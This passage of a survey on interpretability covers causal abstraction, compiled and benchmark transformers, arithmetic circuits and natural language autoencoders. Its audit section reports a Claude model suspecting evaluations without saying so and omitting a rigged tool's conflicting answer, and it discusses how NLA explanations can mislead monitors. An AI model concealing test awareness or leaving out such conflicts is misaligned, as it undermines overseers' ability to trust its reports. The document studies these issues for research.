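- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can be matched to the network's layers in order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, any algorithm that solves the task fits the network perfectly under some map. The second assumption is essential. In the four-bit network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ don't preserve the value of $x_1$, so no map can recover it. But Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly keep all inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding.

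### Fitting algorithms to random networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore fitted nonlinear maps to untrained networks with random weights. On the matching task, one such network reached an interchange accuracy above 80%.

They also used a language task called indirect object identification. A sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with Kristi giving something to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. They tested it on four open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million weights. The two smallest models never learn the task. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm still fitted randomly initialised models of all four sizes perfectly.

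A random network doesn't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover these cases. The map probably learned the task itself, since it was trained on a million swaps labelled with the algorithm's answers. If so, the score reflects the map and the network together, although researchers normally report it as a fact about the network.

Sutter and colleagues exposed the problem by using test sentences with names that were absent from the map's training data. They could no longer fit the algorithm to the random 410-million-weight model, but on the trained model, nonlinear maps still fitted perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well. This check takes little effort, and anyone using such maps could run it.

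But it isn't always enough. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues used a task that two algorithms solve. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ each stand for whether a pair of inputs matches. One algorithm computes $a \land b$ and $b \land c$, and outputs 1 if either is true. The other computes $b$ and $a \lor c$, and outputs 1 if both are true. They trained a separate network to follow each algorithm, so they knew which one each network used.

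| Network trained to follow | Right algorithm, linear map | Wrong algorithm, linear map | Gap with nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$a$ and $b$" or "$b$ and $c$" | about 100% | about 75% | almost none |
| $b$ and "$a$ or $c$" | about 100% | about 65% | none |

The scores in the table are for swaps at the second layer. The nonlinear maps generalised to new random samples, so they had not simply memorised the answers, but they still couldn't be used to distinguish the right algorithm from the wrong one.

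Linear maps did tell the algorithms apart, but the test favored these maps because Sutter and colleagues had trained each network to store its variables in fixed groups of second-layer units, an arrangement that even the simplest map can express. If a network had stored the same variables nonlinearly, a linear map might have given the right algorithm a low score too.

The claim that "almost any network fits almost any algorithm" also has exceptions in practice. On the matching task, the hypothesis that the network first copies $x_1$ stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that $x_1$ was still present in the activations but that the nonlinear map was too small to extract it.

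### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

False fits can also arise without richer maps. Méloux and colleagues found a great many explanations even when they used quite restrictive explanation languages. They trained a network to compute XOR, using two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, so that it was small enough to test every possible circuit.

Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. Méloux and colleagues tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values were consistent with the unit's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The researchers also started from two XOR algorithms and searched the network for places where swapping activations would always give results that agreed with the algorithm. They found 159 such places, with at least one for each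 algorithm.

Their list of readings for one circuit in a similar network shows where some of the numbers come from. Two units in its first layer act as NAND, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and NOR, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. NOR can therefore never be 1 while NAND is 0. A later unit can be read either as copying the NAND unit or as checking whether at least one of the two units is 1, because the two readings give different outputs only in that impossible case.

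A swap can produce that combination. Taking the NAND unit's value from input 11 and the NOR unit's value from input 00 gives 0 and 1, and the two readings now lead to different predictions. Other readings differ in the threshold that separates 0 from 1. A unit with three levels of activation allows two such thresholds, and ordinary outputs don't give a reason to prefer either.

So the largest counts partly reflect small differences in wording. Among the algorithms that passed every swap in the similar network, one combined "not both" with "at least one", while another combined the opposites of those two gates. People would probably call these the same explanation. The disagreement about location is harder to dismiss, because either of two units in the first layer could be matched to "at least one" with a perfect score.

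The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations where an algorithm fit perfectly rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such location, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit counts are too low because the search skipped the densest circuits.

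Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, possibly because a network learning more tasks has less spare capacity. Real models learn far more than four tasks, so the toy results may exaggerate the problem for them. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

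### Expressive power and uniqueness

Choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the candidates to a single explanation here either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a different explanation. They also ask whether uniqueness matters, since someone who only wants to predict or control a network's behaviour can use any explanation that works for that purpose. That is reasonable as long as the inputs stay similar. On new inputs, explanations that used to agree can give different answers, and nobody will know which one to trust.

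*The Dead Salmons* recommends different remedies for different sources of ambiguity. If the language allows too many explanations, researchers should restrict it. If the network contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone, they should ask more questions, typically through more targeted interventions. The NAND and NOR example shows why extra questions help. They didn't help with the nonlinear maps, because each map had already been trained on the swaps meant to test it.

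The usual restriction is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this choice, reporting no known case in which a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable nonlinearly. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have developed clearly nonlinear "onion" representations.

The lack of examples in large models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most searches have used linear methods. Sutter and colleagues point out this circularity and conclude that the choice of map has to depend on the case. In the 410-million-weight model, they found that linear maps became more accurate as the model learned the task, while large nonlinear maps were almost perfectly accurate from the start. This makes the linear results more believable, but linear maps were sometimes more accurate than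 the model itself, so they may also have learned part of the answer.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

One way to avoid this ambiguity is to build a model whose circuit is known in advance. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns programs written in RASP, a language designed around transformers, into transformer weights.

One of their programs computes, at each position, what share of the letters so far are "x". For the string "xacx" the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler first makes a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each one can produce. It then turns each operation into a separate block. An operation at a single position, such as checking whether a letter is "x", becomes part of a feed-forward layer. An operation that combines positions, such as averaging, becomes an attention head.

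Finally, the compiler puts the blocks in order and assembles the weights. It reserves a set of dimensions in the activations for each variable throughout the network, perpendicular to those of every other variable. The letter-counting network has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold information about the input and the other two hold the program's two variables.

In a model compiled with *Tracr*, each step of the program sits in one attention head or feed-forward layer, so a subgraph of these components can describe the program completely. Each variable has its own directions, so a linear map can isolate it. These models are therefore suited to testing both circuit methods and linear-map methods, since they contain the structure each is designed to find.

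Most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero, unlike those in trained networks. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training a projection that compressed the activations into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network still worked with six dimensions instead of 14.

A compressed network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. The original stored each number's target position by activating one of several dimensions, while the compressed version seemed to store it as a single quantity. The planted program no longer exactly described the compressed network. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar" rather than a full validation.

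### Training a network to follow a circuit

*InterpBench* contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for the task with Juana and Kristi. *InterpBench* trains these transformers to follow the circuits instead of using the compiled weights.

They assigned each part of the circuit to a component of the new network and used interchange interventions as a training target. If swapping a value in the compiled network changed its output, swapping the matching component in the new network had to change the output in the same way. An existing method of this kind did not prevent the unassigned components from interfering. For example, suppose the target is $3x + 2$, and the assigned component computes it correctly. Two other components might add $x$ and subtract $x$. The output is still right, and every swap of the assigned component works, but swapping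 only one of the other two changes the answer.

*InterpBench* therefore added a penalty for any change in the output when an unassigned component was swapped. It trained the 16 networks in its main evaluation until both kinds of swap gave the right result 100% of the time on validation data. Without the penalty, components outside the circuit often affected the output. With it, swapping these components or replacing them with their averages had little effect, but replacing some of them with zero still changed the output, because the penalty allows a component to contribute a constant and setting the component to zero removes that constant.

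To make its networks more realistic, *InterpBench* used up to four attention heads per layer, where the compiled versions usually had one or two, and halved the size of each head. This left some heads outside the circuit, so a search method could make mistakes. In one comparison, the distribution of the weights was much closer to an ordinarily trained network's than the distribution of the compiled weights was. The paper also reports running a circuit-finding method on compiled, *InterpBench* and ordinary networks for 11 tasks and removing the components it rejected. The *InterpBench* networks' accuracy followed the ordinary networks' accuracy more closely than the compiled networks' did.

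### How circuit-finding methods score

The evaluation compared five methods on the 16 main networks. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) intervenes on connections to find which ones matter. Subnetwork probing learns which components to keep, and a second version learns which connections to keep. Edge attribution patching estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and a version with integrated gradients averages the gradients over several points. The score is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside it.

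ACDC did significantly better than both versions of subnetwork probing and the basic version of edge attribution patching. Against subnetwork probing on components, the effect size was about 0.74, so a randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen score from the other method about 74% of the time. ACDC did not differ significantly from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. The paper concludes from this that the two are equally good, but 16 networks may be too few to reveal a modest difference.

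An earlier comparison on natural models had found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. That study used circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, along with a few compiled ones. A circuit worked out by hand may be incomplete, so a method could be marked wrong for finding a real connection that people had missed. But the *InterpBench* ranking may also have been affected by the networks' very small gradients, which possibly came from training them to perfection. This could explain why some of the gradient-based methods did badly.

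The paper describes the benchmark as a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that can't find the circuits here won't give faithful results on the largest language models. This is plausible if the method searches badly, but less plausible if it fails only because the gradients are unusually small.

Success on the benchmark is also limited evidence. As with *Tracr*, the planted circuits consist of whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, so the test doesn't cover cases where a variable is spread over parts of several heads. The penalty on unassigned components removes the backup pathways that make ablation misleading in natural networks. Each network also performs only one task, while a language model uses the same components for many. The benchmark paper suggests planting circuits in combinations of units, which would address the first limit, and putting several circuits in one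 network, which would address the last.

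## Arithmetic in trained networks

*Tracr* and *InterpBench* describe networks built to implement known algorithms. Researchers who train a network on arithmetic know the right answer to every problem but not the method the network learns, so they have had to find their own language for describing it.

### Adding on a circle

Addition modulo $p$ keeps only the remainder after division by $p$, so 3 + 5 is 1 modulo 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised those pairs early on. After about 10,000 passes through them, it suddenly began to get nearly all the others right.

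Its weights turned out to be periodic in the input numbers. In the method that Nanda and colleagues reconstructed, the network places the number $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi ka/p$. The frequency $k$ is how many times the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ wind around the circle. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and adds two angles with identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$. Each candidate answer $c$ then gets a score, which is a weighted sum over a few frequencies of

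$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

With $p = 7$, equal weights and $k = 1, 2, 3$, the right answer scores 3, because $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 7 and all three cosines are 1. Every wrong answer scores −0.5. At a wrong answer, the cosines for $k = 0$ to 6 come from seven evenly spaced points on a circle, so they add up to zero. The cosine for $k = 0$ is 1, and those for 4, 5 and 6 equal those for 3, 2 and 1, so the score $S$ satisfies $1 + 2S = 0$. For an answer that is off by one, the three cosines are 0.623, −0.223 and −0.901.

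With $k=1$ alone, the right answer would still score highest, at 1, but the next-best answer would score 0.623. Adding frequencies widens the gap. The trained network used five of the 56 available frequencies, and the formula explained 95% of the variance in its scores. Removing those five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

### One sum in four languages

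Consider how the idealised network for $p = 7$ would look in other explanation languages when it adds 3 and 5.

A rule table has 49 entries, one of which is "3 and 5 give 1". It predicts every answer correctly.

Importance scores are less informative, because they are the same for all 49 pairs. The score of each candidate answer averages zero over all pairs. It stays at zero if we reveal only one number, because the other can still lead to any remainder. Revealing both raises the score of the right answer to 3, so each number gets a Shapley value of 1.5.

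Three circles give each number a position with six coordinates. The dot product of two numbers' positions is the same cosine sum as before, so it is 3 for a number with itself and −0.5 for any two different numbers. The seven numbers are therefore all equally far apart. A dictionary of single feature directions, one per number, rebuilds every position exactly with one active entry at a time. Someone reading the dictionary would find entries for "3", "5" and "1", but nothing about the circles or why 3 + 5 gives 1 modulo 7.

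| Language | Explanation of 3 + 5 | Size for $p = 113$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rule table | "3 and 5 give 1" | 12,769 rules |
| Importance scores | 1.5 for each number | two scores, the same for every pair |
| Single directions | "first is 3", "second is 5", "answer is 1" | 339 directions |
| Circles | turn by 3 steps, then by 5 | five frequencies |

The rule table fits every output and the dictionary fits every position, so, as before, the residual error gives no hint of the circles.

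### Clock or pizza?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that some networks use circles in a different way. They called the method above the clock and the new one the pizza. The clock has to multiply cosines and sines of $a$ by those of $b$. The pizza just averages the two points on the circle, which gives a midpoint at

$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\left(\cos\frac{\pi k(a+b)}{p},\ \sin\frac{\pi k(a+b)}{p}\right).$$

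The midpoint lies on a line through the centre that depends only on the sum, so the network can compute the answer from that line. This takes operations like absolute value, which are easy to build from ReLU units. But the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on the difference between the numbers. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. The midpoints of both pairs fall at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. The pizza's scores therefore contain an extra factor, $|\cos(\pi k(a-b)/p)|$, that the clock's scores lack.

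Zhong and colleagues looked for this factor in two networks trained on addition modulo 59, a standard transformer and one with fixed attention that weighted all positions equally. The score of the right answer depended strongly on $a-b$ in the fixed-attention network but not in the standard one. When they kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula explained 75%. Someone who had only the clock formula might have taken that 75% for partial success.

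By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular representations, and the share was 12% or lower in deeper ones. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The researchers left the analysis of these networks to future work.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction between the clock and pizza algorithms. They downloaded one network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and examined all the neurons with the same frequency together, before the ReLU step. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as expected for the pizza algorithm. In a comparison of 703 trained networks, the standard and fixed-attention designs were almost indistinguishable by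 where their neurons were most active. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

I find the disc convincing evidence about the neurons' inputs, but the two networks' outputs did differ in the ways Zhong and colleagues measured. Part of the dispute is therefore about how big a difference must be to count as a new algorithm.

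An earlier paper from largely the same group, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), avoids that question by describing the networks more abstractly. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime modulus like 113 can't be split this way, but each frequency can still narrow the answer down to numbers that lie close together on its circle, and a few frequencies together can identify it. This account predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and the group found this growth in clock networks, pizza networks and plain multilayer networks. The account fits more networks than either rival account because it doesn't specify how each network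 narrows the answer down.

### Multiplication in the wrong order

Networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime seemed much messier. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) assumed that these networks use trigonometric identities, as they do for addition, and found components at all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that the mess came from listing the numbers in their usual order.

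Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3^0 to 3^5 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. We can label each number with its exponent, so 6 gets the label 3 and 4 gets the label 4. To multiply 6 by 4, we add their labels, which gives 7, or 1 after wrapping around at 6. The number with label 1 is 3, which is also the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. The labels turn multiplication into addition, so a network can do it on a circle.

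Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113 and analysed it in both orders:

| | Usual order | Order of exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies that stand out | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons dominated by one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

A sum of waves can reproduce any list of numbers if it may use every frequency, so the earlier description was correct but long. It made the network look complicated for the same reason a million-leaf tree makes parity look complicated. Nguyen's evidence comes from patterns in weights and activations rather than interventions, though the pattern also appeared for ten different primes. The relabelling came from textbook algebra, and for most tasks no textbook supplies the right one.

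### Two accounts of permutations

A permutation rearranges a list, and applying two in a row gives another permutation. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to combine pairs of the 120 permutations of five items. They proposed that the networks turn each permutation into a matrix, multiply the two matrices and compare the product with each candidate answer. Mathematicians call such a system of matrices a representation. The circle method is a special case, because a two-by-two matrix can describe a rotation.

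Chughtai and colleagues had strong evidence by the usual standards. Score patterns predicted from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs, and removing the rest did not hurt performance. The weights that encode the inputs consisted almost entirely of entries from the same two representations. They also reported finding the product matrices in the hidden layer.

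Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same setup and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the input to a typical neuron took only a few distinct values. For instance, it might take one value for all 24 permutations that put item 1 first, another for the 24 that put item 2 first, and so on. These sets of permutations are called cosets.

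In one example, the first permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to a neuron, and so does the second. The contributions cancel exactly when the combined permutation puts a certain item in a certain position, so the neuron can help rule out that placement. There are 25 combinations of item and position, and together they identify every permutation.

Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. Removing all the neurons that didn't fit the pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if only cancellation matters. Replacing ReLU with absolute value lowered the loss. They couldn't find any matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial case of multiplying +1 and −1. They also showed that shared cosets would produce output patterns similar to those Chughtai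 and colleagues had seen.

### Grading explanations by proof

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both accounts were right about individual neurons but incomplete about how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors. For five items, the simplest set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the network needs at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. This also explains why networks in the earlier results learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, which needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

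The accounts were compared using an approach from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The researcher turns an explanation into a program that reads the network's weights and calculates a minimum accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so the program must be faster than that.

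The program first builds a network that follows the explanation perfectly and calculates how far the right answer leads. Then it calculates the most that the real network's deviations could reduce that lead. If the lead is 5 and the deviations can remove at most 3, the real network must be right. If they could remove 6, the program can't guarantee that the network is right on that input.

| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy, 100 networks | Average time |
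|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| Shuffled vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average is 50.4%, but the shuffled-vector program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for most of the others. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of those networks actually departed from the explanation, for example by leaving out some of the pairs.

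Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew the coset account couldn't describe, and got results in the same direction. The interventions therefore hadn't settled whether the account was correct. An incorrect account is less likely to pass a test that requires a proof, because the proof has to cover everything in the network that could change the answer.

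But a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the guarantee also depends on how someone translates the explanation into a program. Wu and colleagues admit their translation of the coset account may have been too pessimistic. The method also scales badly. *Compact Proofs* tested it on small transformers that find the largest number in a list, and identified the build-up of small, patternless errors as a key obstacle.

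### Helices in language models

Language models learn addition from ordinary text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models with six to eight billion weights add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activation for a number $a$ is roughly a linear function of nine quantities: $a$ itself, and the cosine and sine of $2\pi a/T$ for $T = 2, 5, 10$ and $100$. They call this representation a helix. The terms with period 10 depend only on the last digit, and those with period 2 depend only on whether the number is even.

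To test whether the helix matters, "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the activation for the first number with a fitted version of another number's activation, and measured how much the score of the answer to the new sum rose. It compared the helix fit with a polynomial fit and with a fit using the main directions of variation in the activations (PCA).

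| Task | Real activation | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |

The helix does very well on addition and subtraction, but PCA beats it on the other two tasks, so the activations probably contain something the helix leaves out. The periods were also partly the researchers' choice, and they included 100 in part because people write numbers in base 10. As a check, they fitted a helix to the numbers in scrambled order, and that helix had no effect on the answers.

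"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the models add by the clock method. In GPT-J, attention heads bring together the helices for the two numbers, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But the study could not isolate how the model computes the sum's helix from the other two, the step that would distinguish the clock method from the pizza method or something else.

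### A bag of heuristics

In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues proposed that language models have no general algorithm for arithmetic, only a large collection of rules of thumb. According to *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), Nikankin's team identified the neurons that matter for arithmetic and described each one by when it is active and what it does. One neuron might promote answers in a certain range, while another might promote answers ending in a certain digit. No single neuron determines the answer, but their combined effect is strongest for the correct answer.

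The same neuron can fit both this description and the helix, even though the two sound incompatible. Suppose a neuron's input is $\cos(2\pi(a+b-5)/10)$ and it becomes active above 0.5, which happens exactly when $a+b$ ends in 4, 5 or 6. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading the helix, while Nikankin and colleagues would describe it as a heuristic about last digits. The accounts differ over whether such neurons together form a general procedure, so looking at more of them won't settle the disagreement.

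*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits than it had trained on, even when it was given better internal access to numerical information such as last digits. This is evidence against a fully general procedure, but longer numbers are also harder to represent, so the procedure may not be what failed. *Close enough?* (2026) describes research on ten-digit sums in which wrong digits tended to be off by exactly one, because noise pushed an internal carry signal over a boundary. A model that only looked up memorised digit rules would be less likely to make that mistake.

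The 2026 study of comparing quantities has a better design for choosing between explanations. It tests several candidates specified in advance, including the correct rule, by measuring how well each predicts the model's answers and its response to interventions. The heuristics named in the study's title predicted these best. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, although addition modulo the length of the cycle would seem the obvious choice.

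### Counting characters

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more practical kind of arithmetic in 2025. When a text has lines of fixed width, a language model has to predict where each line will break. It receives chunks of text rather than letters, so it must track how many characters the line contains so far and work out whether the next word will fit.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found a family of sparse features that are each active over a range of character counts, much as Bhalla and colleagues' tiling would suggest. They also found that the counts lie along a single curve that winds through about six dimensions. Certain attention heads rotate this curve so that the current count lines up with the line width when the line is nearly full. A description of this step using only the features would also fit the activations, but it would be a long list of interactions between ranges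 instead of a single rotation.

### How Claude explains its own addition

Also in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the same model adds 36 and 59, using the transcoder method from the Dallas example. They found two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, at roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together, the two results give 95. *Close enough?* describes a similar split from 2024 research, in which some layers approximate an answer's magnitude while others handle remainders.

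When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but it doesn't match the paths the researchers traced in the model.

A few ordinary English sentences are enough to describe the two paths, so the limits of the language don't explain why the model gave a different explanation. It probably did so because its training text contains many explanations of how to carry the 1.

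## Explanations in ordinary English

Claude's account of how it adds numbers is one kind of explanation in English. Researchers can also have a language model write an explanation from another network's activations, or from a record of them.

Explanations in ordinary English started with single neurons. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-4 passages in which each word was marked with a number showing how active one GPT-2 neuron was on it. GPT-4 wrote a short label for the neuron, then used only the label to predict the neuron's activity on other passages. The label was scored by how closely the predicted activity matched the real activity. Of 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000 had a label that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Researchers later labelled the entries of sparse autoencoders in the same way.

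Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, repeat a warning from the OpenAI team that a label can score well by naming something that often appears alongside what the neuron responds to, and then fail on different data. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) tested labels on different data, using SAEs for models that search medical texts. Labels based on one collection of texts helped to predict which features would be active in five others. But the test compared texts that activated a feature strongly with texts that didn't activate it at all, up to three of each, and a label can be much too broad and still pass. If a feature responds only to "Tuesday" and none of the inactive texts mentions a weekday, the label "days of the week" is enough to sort all six texts correctly.

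*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to write a feature's label from its direction, without example texts. The trained model also works on a second dictionary for the same network, and on other networks once a small adapter translates their directions. With or without example texts, labels inherit the dictionary's errors. For example, if an SAE has split a circle into 32 arcs, someone could read 32 accurate labels without learning that the arcs form a circle.

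### From an activation to English and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build both halves of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which has no dictionary, from copies of the language model they want to explain.

The verbalizer is a complete copy of the model. It receives a fixed prompt asking for four or five snippets that describe a vector, and the researchers insert the activation at one position in place of a word's usual list of numbers. The verbalizer never sees the original conversation. The reconstructor is a copy cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads the verbalizer's text, and a learned linear formula turns its activation at the last position into a guess at the original activation.

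Untrained copies produce nonsense because the verbalizer has never received a mid-network activation in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be tracking at each point to predict the next words. They trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's answer from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the answer.

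After that, nobody supplies any more descriptions. The verbalizer writes several texts for each activation $h$, the reconstructor turns each text into a guess $\hat h$, and training makes the texts with the smallest errors more likely. The reconstructor meanwhile learns from the same texts by ordinary regression. Apart from a rescaling of the error, the verbalizer's training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\text{verbalizer now} \,\Vert\, \text{verbalizer after the warm start}\right).$$

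The KL term measures how far the verbalizer's word choices have moved from those it made after the warm start, and $\beta$ sets the term's weight. Without a restraint like this, training rewards any text the reconstructor can use. In some early runs without the warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving.

So the explanation language here is narrower than English. It consists of texts under 500 tokens (words or parts of words), in a style fairly close to Claude's in the warm start.

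### What the missing share can mean

The usual score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Some of the missing 20–40% is estimation error, because the score was still rising, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Some may come from the limit on length. The rest could be parts of the model's thinking that English can't express, but nobody can tell from the score how large that share is.

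Variance is also a poor guide to importance. Suppose the topic of the text accounts for 95% of the variance in a set of activations, and a signal that the text may be a test of the model accounts for the other 5%. An NLA that described only the topic would score 0.95. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives a real example from GPT-2 small. On a version of the Juana and Kristi task, fifteen SAE features that responded strongly to particular names explained 31% of the variance in the relevant activations, while the full SAE explained 99.7%. Yet switching off all fifteen left the model correct on 98% of the prompts.

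The share that an NLA explains also doesn't indicate whether its explanations are true. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They gave one an ordinary warm start. For the other, they told Claude to write descriptions in which every statement was false.

| Warm start | Variance explained | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims at the end |
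|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuild activations almost equally well, although nearly everything the second one produces is wrong. This may be partly because Claude kept quoting the last word of the text correctly even when told to invent everything. In a side experiment, an NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last word, explained 0.67 of the variance, so a few true fragments may be enough for a good reconstruction. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 explained only 0.61 but produced far more plausible claims than either of these.

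### Findings from audits

Even so, NLAs have led researchers to hypotheses they could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to users who wrote in English. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before anything in the prompt suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and found such examples in the data.

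In another case, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the explanations, the model had already worked out 491 and relied on that. A circuit-style analysis supported this account, because it found that an "ends in 91" feature was active while the model was still reading the problem.

They also looked for signs that Opus suspected a test without saying so. They sampled 50 positions from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never said it suspected a test. In ordinary coding sessions, the rate was 4% (two of 50, both about designing evaluations). The rate fell or stayed level when they made test prompts more realistic. It rose when they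 steered the model towards a sense of being tested and fell when they steered it away.

### Identifying without describing

Šekrst and Geld object that a sentence can pick out an activation without describing what the activation does. Suppose we explain an activation by saying that it occurs around words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false purpose in similar words, would hardly change the score.

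Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related result. Suppose we swap "rewarded" and "penalised" in everything the verbalizer writes, and swap them back before the reconstructor reads it. The reconstructions are as good as before, but a person who reads the swapped text gets each case backwards. So even a perfect reconstruction score cannot guarantee that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean.

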